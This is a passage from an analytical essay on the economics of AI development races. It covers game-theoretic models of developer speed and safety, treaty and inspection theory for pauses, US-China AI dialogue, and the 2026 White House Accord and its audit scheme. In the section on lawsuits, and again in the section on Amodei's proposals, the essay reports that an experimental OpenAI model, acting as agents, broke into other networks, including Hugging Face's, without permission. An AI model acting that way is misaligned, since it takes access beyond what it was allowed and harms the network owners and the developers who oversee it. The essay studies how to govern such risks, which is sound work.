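Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. In the milder scenario it accounts for 69 or 20 percent, depending on the order, and 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap there. Making each developer bear the losses it imposes on its rivals would help a good deal in both scenarios, but it would still leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in the dangerous one.

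### Slowing down alone, and publishing everything

If only one developer adopts the common rule's pace, it achieves about a quarter of what the rule would. Its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of the danger came from those rivals, and they are still moving fast.

The restrained developer also makes everyone else safer at a loss to itself. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its stake loses about a fifth of its expected value, even though it is now more likely to survive. Each rival's stake more than doubles in value, because the rival is more likely both to survive and to win.

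Rivals might not slow down when one developer does. For small changes in speed, Gan finds that two rivals follow a restrained developer only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. This qualifies the more hopeful result that UChicago News describes, in which a convincing commitment to caution makes competitors more cautious too. Nobody knows how much of the value of very capable AI will go to whoever builds it first, so a company would be taking a risk by counting on either response. A joint promise to slow down would also be hard to rely on, since each signatory would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not limit speed.

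In the model, complete openness would slow developers to the pace of the common rule, even if no rule were in force. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would bring no competitive advantage. Each developer's research would also move all three forward together, so each would weigh the whole danger against the small benefit of finishing sooner.

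In practice, openness would fall well short of this. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and it can withhold its best work. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out. Gan treats the danger as AI escaping human control, and so also leaves out criminals who might use what the developers publish.

### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

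The 18 months and the 75 percent in this scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore cannot test whether a prize is what drives real companies. It shows how strong the incentive from a prize would have to be for companies to race this hard despite this much danger.

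If the dangerous period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers settle on spending half their compute on research. With the contest as strong as in the main case, they then spend 95 percent on research, which is all of it except the safety share. The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone then push developers beyond half. This is awkward because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan reasonably expects an all-out race to be riskier than a general forecast would suggest.

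The model's most important assumption is probably that each month of safety research lowers the danger of every later system. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. At three quarters of the assumed rate of learning, developers race at the maximum and the risk is 89 percent.

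Gan also fixes safety work at 5 percent of compute. If every developer must instead spend 25 percent on it, racing developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute away from customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. Developers in the model give up customers easily because they earn nothing from them during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably respond less strongly.

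### When developers choose how careful to be

The idea that a race reduces safety appears earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1, and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

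A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But with n equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

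s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams and both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
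| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

It is always safest here for teams not to know how large the leads are, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This does not contradict Gan's result about openness, because developers that share their findings lose their leads, while the teams here learn only the size of the leads.

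Every team in this model loses everything in a disaster, yet most still take large risks. The worse a disaster would be than losing the race, the more a team holds back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the extreme conclusion that if the first developer will permanently dominate all the others, racers press on however large the catastrophe could be. That conclusion is convincing only if the rival would build an equally dangerous system anyway, so that holding back makes nobody safer. In Gan's model, holding back does remove some of the danger, so the size of the loss still matters.

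Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

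Suppose the first firm to build a system has an even chance of gaining 10 or of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. On average it loses 5. A firm that stays out while a rival builds the same system gains nothing or loses 20, so on average it loses 10. Each firm would rather be first than second, but would most prefer that nobody built the system. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may ask for regulation for this purely self-interested reason.

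In this model, giving each firm more money or compute always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, since they spend part of the increase on safety, but it makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

Economists disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. With two developers in Gan's model, each spends 11 percent of its compute on research and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each spends 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own full share of danger, developers may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the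 three economists behind the AGI paper, finds that extra players make everyone less reckless, and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can last. In that model, the harm comes from having a second competitor at all. The benefit of merging four developers into three is therefore much less certain than Gan's first figures suggest.

### How much trust cooperation needs

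A developer that would hold back if its rivals did has to judge how likely they are to do so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, set out the calculation. A developer should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. The developer gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does. In the assurance game near the start, these payoffs were 6, −3, 5 and −2, so a developer should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma there, a developer does better by not cooperating, however likely its rival is to cooperate.

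Trust is one of five factors that favour cooperation, and the other four come from the payoffs. The table shows how much trust the developer needs after each payoff improves by half a unit. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Change | Trust needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint is worth more (a = 6.5) | 40 percent | Companies that fight online fraud meet to share what they have learned |
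| Restraint alone costs less (b = −2.5) | 33 percent | The EU bans lead solder in electronics, so a maker that complies has little to fear there from one that does not |
| Taking advantage pays less (c = 4.5) | 40 percent | A USB plug that ignores the standard fits almost nothing |
| A race is worse for both (d = −2.5) | 33 percent | After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate |

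Compliance is easy to check in most of these examples, since anyone can see whether a plug fits, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI model is safe. Close competition adds to the problem because a developer can then take the lead with only a little cheating. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. If rivals believed such a promise, a careful leader would have less to fear from slowing down.

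### A race with a private penalty

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, only the careless player bore the penalty, so the results are better evidence about fines and lawsuits than about a shared catastrophe.

Two players who both chose safe development in a round earned 1 point each, and two who both chose unsafe development earned 2 each. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study that had AI models play the same game,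 points out that a loser never faced this penalty.

The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The difference may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers added the 10 percent group later. In that group, 69 percent of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

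The payoffs help to explain why a much heavier penalty had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also stays safe gets 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize and, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, adds only a 10 percent chance of losing it, for an expected 99 points. Because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of unsafe moves, it does not deter a player from making the one move needed to win.

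The paper offers only weak evidence for its title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was one step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe development. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play. The evidence that players tend to copy a rival's last move is much stronger.

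### Customers, lawsuits and regulators

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The same pressures apply to AI developers, though less strongly so far.

Customers punish failures that they notice and that hurt them, but they can rarely judge for themselves how safe a model is. They also have little selfish reason to pay a careful developer more for protection against a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would harm that developer's customers as much as other developers' customers.

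Courts can take account of people who never bought the product. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained access to several computer networks without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen states alleged that the model had lacked adequate safeguards and demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena in August. California's attorney general also opened an investigation. He had extra leverage because he had approved OpenAI's restructuring the year before in return for binding security commitments, including a committee to review each model, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports.

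Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The state accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety (Fortune, 2026) and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, 2026).

Penalties of this kind would have to be very large to slow a race. In Gan's main scenario, finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's stake, counting only the prize. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $25 billion, equal to Florida's maximum penalty for 2.5 million violations. The expected penalty would have to rise by that much for every month the company gained.

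Lawsuits can give a developer a stronger reason to do safety work when that work does not put its lead at risk. If a company expects to lose $1 billion in lawsuits when a test goes wrong, and better isolation of the system would cut the chance of that by ten percentage points, it should be willing to pay up to $100 million for the isolation. The same isolation might also contain a more dangerous system.

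Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. If the harm were human extinction, no court would be left to award damages. Askell and colleagues therefore expect that, if AI advances in sudden leaps, rules that apply before release will work better than damages awarded afterwards.

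Such rules depend on regulators who usually know less about a system than the company that built it, and even a breach can be hard to establish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a disagreement over whether OpenAI broke the law with a model it released in February. A developer can also move to a country with weaker rules, which limits how much any one government can make it pay.

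## Whether states can keep an agreement that serves them

A limit on frontier AI would need the support of several governments, but no court or police force can make a government keep its word. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party is better off keeping it than leaving. The economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states can sustain such an agreement. Large groups often fail even when every member would gain, but pairs do much better.

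### Ten states and a treaty

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) models equal states that each decide whether to contribute to a global public good. Suppose there are ten states, and each contribution takes 3.5 from the state that makes it and gives 1 to every state, including that one. No state contributes alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten contribute, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

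A treaty among four of the ten states holds. Each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gains 4 without contributing. Members would rather be outsiders, but if one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to contribute. They would therefore stop, and the state that left would gain nothing. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it would gain 1.5 as a member but already gains 4 outside.

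All ten states could sign a treaty under which everyone stops contributing if anyone leaves, but the threat would not be believable. If one state left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by continuing to contribute, so they would do better not to carry out the threat. The state that left would then gain 9 instead of the 6.5 it would gain by staying. Barrett counts a treaty as self-enforcing only if its members would still want to carry out the punishment after meeting to discuss it.

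The next table changes the cost of a contribution and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of a contribution | States in the treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No outsiders | 0.5 |

All ten states sign only when they have almost nothing to gain from it. With these payoffs, the treaty is no larger even if states always keep their promises, because the difficulty is getting them to sign. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists came to agree that coalitions are small by studying particular formulas, so other payoffs may give other results.

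Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett explains that the benefits were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving outside its membership, and it restricts trade with non-members. In the ten-state example, a state that stays out saves 3.5 and loses 1, so a trade penalty of more than 2.5 would bring in all ten. An embargo on AI chips might work the same way, if members were willing to accept the lost sales.

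### Two states and the value of a lead

With two states and a cost of 1.5, each gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if both contribute. If one stops, the other would lose 0.5 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both gain nothing. The full agreement therefore holds, as it does in Barrett's model for any two states that would both gain from cooperating.

This is encouraging for AI if only the United States and China can build the most dangerous systems. A third state with the same ability would stay out, because it would gain 2 by doing so and only 1.5 by joining. It could also do more harm than an ordinary free rider, because its own systems might cause the catastrophe.

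The model leaves out the military and economic value of a lead. In the model, a state that stops contributing saves money but does not gain better weapons or take over its rival's markets. Suppose a secret breach brings a lead worth 2 if the rival notices too late, and leaves both states with nothing if the rival notices in time. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.5, so each state will keep it only if the rival has at least a 75 percent chance of noticing in time. If the lead is worth 10, that chance must be at least 95 percent.

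### An unknown danger threshold

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when groups did not know where the danger threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

The number of states affects how much harm the uncertainty does. Suppose a state loses 3.5 by holding back, and each state loses 15 in a catastrophe, which happens if too few hold back. If all ten states must hold back to prevent it, one that drops out gains 3.5 and loses 15, so they all stay in. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, dropping out raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. The expected loss is then 1.5, which is less than the 3.5 gained, so a selfish state leaves.

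Suppose there are two states, and preventing a catastrophe is equally likely to require one or both of them to hold back. If one drops out, the chance of catastrophe rises by 50 percentage points. That state's expected loss is 7.5, so both stay in the agreement. Ten states would also stay if each would lose more than 35 in a catastrophe.

The level of capability at which AI becomes catastrophic is uncertain, but only a few states lead in AI and the potential loss is enormous. If any one state's system could cause the catastrophe, every state would have to hold back to prevent it, and none could safely rely on the others' restraint. The uncertainty about capability is a bigger problem, because each government can tell itself that the next model is still safe.

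### When a foreign rival keeps racing

Gan's common rule for three developers would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent if they had no foreign competition. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and keeps developing at full speed. The rival would overtake the restrained developers after about 14 months.

If the leading country insists on staying ahead, the best fixed share of compute for capability research is 2.5 percent. The chance of a catastrophe in either country is then 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both race. A domestic rule that looked very effective without foreign competition therefore loses most of its benefit.

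Some domestic rules make the world more dangerous. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but raises it from 80 to 97 percent when a rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to reach those stages too.

The leader has some room to slow down alone. About four fifths of the rival's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source dwindles as the rival catches up. A rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. If the leader used those 12 months for safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 29 percent.

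A 12-month pause by both countries is only slightly better, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, but a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent. This assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country gets through the dangerous period, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If each country has to get through the period by itself, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

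### How long inspections can protect a pause

Gan also asks whether two countries could keep to a joint 36-month pause. The table shows the payoff to one country in the main example.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it escapes discovery for long enough, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own program. If the chance of timely discovery is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. So inspectors can deter cheating without catching most of it. A cautious government might still want better odds, since at that rate about two thirds of breaches would succeed.

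A discovery of cheating is timely if it comes before the cheating country overtakes the paused leader. The time available shrinks as compute grows, so inspections have to become more intensive. A similar problem arises among private developers when rivals learn of a new model only after a delay. In the next table, compute doubles every six months, and the last column subtracts the cost of inspections.

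| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so from shortly before month 19 the countries are no longer willing to pay for inspections. The agreement can last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but it never starts if they cost twice as much.

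How long the agreement lasts also depends on how fast countries add chips. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only about 11 months. In this model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. A promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research extends the agreement to month 25, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable.

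Evenly matched countries are harder to hold to an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much inspection, more than the countries would pay for in the main example. Barrett's two equal states don't have this problem because each can see what the other is doing.

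Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier to keep. If a race carries the 80 percent risk in Gan's scenario, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than restart. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could then hold until about month 10. In the milder scenario, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement would last only a few days.

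Gan chose the numbers for illustration and has no evidence on how much governments value survival or control over AI, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

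The model omits the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this risk is why arms control agreements are rare.

### What rivals know about each other

Inspectors also learn how close the two countries are in the race, and this knowledge can make the race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety to win, so that luck also affects who wins.

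States can be careful when they learn that they are far apart in capability, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader doesn't need to hurry. If they learn that they are close, they take less care, as in the original model. If the better-performing state always wins, the leader's level of safety, from 0 to 1, equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. When enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 makes the leader completely careful, while a lead of 0.18 reduces its safety to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

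When luck matters more, cutting corners is less likely to decide the race, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer until a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning, and secrecy is safer beyond that point. This suggests that governments should be wary of revealing that an AI race is close unless they also agree on limits.

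The danger is greater if the losing state's system can also cause the disaster, as is plausible for AI. Suppose neither state knows how capable it is, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If both states' safety affects the risk of disaster equally, they choose half the level of safety they would choose if only the winner's did, because each state's caution slows only that state but protects its rival too.

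A false belief about a rival can speed up an arms race, as it did with missiles in the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this and other cases to illustrate their model, so they do not test it.

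### Leaders and laggards

A wide gap between rivals is not always safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits until it catches up before deploying a risky version, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it may deploy a risky version as its only chance to win, and the danger falls when it catches up. Making the technology somewhat safer can also increase the danger, because a state that was waiting may decide the risk is now worth taking.

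This is a problem for governments that hope to gain time by widening their lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader increases the time the rival needs to catch up from 12 months to 15. The leader can then pause for longer, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. But Gan assumes that the rival behaves as before. If Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are right, a capable and hostile rival that was falling further behind might take larger risks, which would remove some of the benefit. A leader could reduce that temptation by sharing other technology in return for restraint, as Stafford and Trager propose.

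### When only one side cares about later generations

Concern for later generations can make a state more willing to pay, but it can also weaken that state's bargaining position. Suppose a system for monitoring AI incidents costs 10. A rich country values it at 7 and a poor one at 4, so neither will pay for it alone. They can fund it together, but only if the poor country pays at least 3. If voters in the rich country start to care about later generations and value the system at 12, their government will pay the whole 10, so the poor country can pay nothing.

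Sandler describes this uneven burden. The burden also depends on how countries' contributions combine, and some ways of combining them leave rich countries with less of it. When people alive today choose their contributions based partly on what later generations will do, countries share the burden somewhat more evenly but provide less of the good overall.

A country that cares about later generations could fund AI inspections or safety research that everyone uses. But a joint pause requires both the American and Chinese governments to want it for their own reasons, because neither country can make up for a lack of restraint in the other.

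### What Washington and Beijing say they want

American and Chinese interests arguably overlap, because even a government that cares only about its own power has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, wherever it comes from. Both governments also want to avoid a war that starts because one side mistakes an AI accident for an attack. China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance called AI an international public good.

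The two governments took a small step in September 2026, when President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council issued a nearly identical statement. A few days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

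In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China must work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the dialogue would include sharing ways to test models. Sharing warnings and testing methods is a natural place to start, because both countries can benefit without giving up much of their competitive position.

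The case against overlapping interests is that both governments also want the advantages of leading in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance that would bring economic and military benefits. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in November that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

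Many people in China distrust American motives. In July 2026 Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American request for talks as a sign that the United States feared losing the race. They expected the United States to tighten controls on Chinese AI, and thought this would make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If they are right, the controls may gain the United States less time than Gan's figures suggest, because a rival that relies on its own research catches up faster when the leader pauses.

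Opinion in China varies, though. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* describes official resistance to a slowdown, but finds that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of the idea rather than flatly opposed. Chinese policy has also moved back and forth between control and growth as the country's view of its technological and economic position has changed, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). An agreement that China welcomes one year may therefore look much less attractive a few years later.

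Public statements cannot settle whether the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A government that planned to race would also be glad to receive its rival's incident reports. Accepting inspectors in its data centres would be better evidence that it was willing to hold back, because inspections would make secret racing harder. The incident channel is a much smaller commitment. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

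## What the views imply for global oversight, and what exists

The United States and China can use their incident channel to warn each other, but it doesn't fund safety research or slow AI development. How much that matters depends on why people would pay for safety, because oversight has a different purpose under each of the four views.

### What oversight would have to do

If safety work mainly benefits later generations, somebody has to speak for people who can't vote yet, and the living have to pay for the work through taxes. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes to them but can't overrule them. A government can also protect later generations by making its officials use a low discount rate. Living voters can undo either protection by electing a government that abolishes the commissioner or raises the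 rate.

If living people gain enough from safety work, their governments can fund it through ordinary budgets. A finance ministry would need a list of projects, an estimate of how much risk each one removes per billion dollars, and partners to share the cost. It would not need power over AI developers. But funding safety work doesn't stop companies from racing, so this approach is enough only if good safety research can keep up with AI development at full speed.

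People who gain from speed will want evidence that any delay is worthwhile. A law could let a limit expire after a year unless the regulator showed that the time had made AI safer. If the risk is 20 percent, the average person alive today should want a year's wait to cut it by about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure risk that finely, so a regulator would have to rely on milestones, such as a new way of detecting deception that works on current models.

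Rivals willing to hold each other back need a common rule clear enough that everyone can tell when someone has broken it. They also need to know what the others have built but not yet released. The prospect of a renewed race can then deter much of the rule-breaking that a fine would. This fails if developers think the danger is small. A government that disagreed would then have to force them to slow down.

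### The open letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By late September, Fudenberg and Koh counted more than 1,300 names.

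The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, a much smaller request than a slowdown. Someone hoping for an early cure loses nothing if officials learn to count chips or inspect a training run. Those methods also take time to develop, so a government that waits for an emergency may not have them when it needs them.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei's essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

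1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
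3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The idea comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

Pacing in this sense means that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It does not require training to stop. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

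This is close to what is needed in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators could shorten the time before rivals learn of an unreleased AI model. The second step is a common rule. But the evaluators would have to be free to tell someone outside the company what they see. If they are allowed to report accidents but not capabilities, rivals will still have to guess how far ahead a competitor is.

The second step also runs into competition law, since companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The same problem arises in an earlier scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer pauses the relevant work whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and tells the others, who pause similar work. They all resume once they have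 adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, from a purely voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one that the law requires. A legal duty largely avoids the cartel problem because the companies are obeying the state rather than making a deal among themselves. Under the voluntary version, a developer that doesn't want to pause also has a reason not to test very hard, and a legal duty deals with that too.

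### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

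- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. Their text creates no new legal requirements but leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Gan notes that it also sets no penalties and does not deal with speed.

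The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

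The accord does little for any of the four jobs. It raises no public money, gives nobody the task of representing later generations and delays nothing. Its controls do apply to all six signatories, so a company that audits its models has less reason to fear that an American rival is saving money by skipping audits. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish the results, so its rivals learn nothing from the audit about any models it is hiding.

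The audits may not be very thorough either. Patrick Sullivan, who works for the auditing firm A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors because, without them, careful firms can lose work to careless ones that charge less. Sullivan has a commercial interest in such rules, but his argument is sound, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

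### A government cap on risk

In June, Amodei had already called for the stronger measures of mandatory testing and legal power to block dangerous releases, which went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside his June essay.

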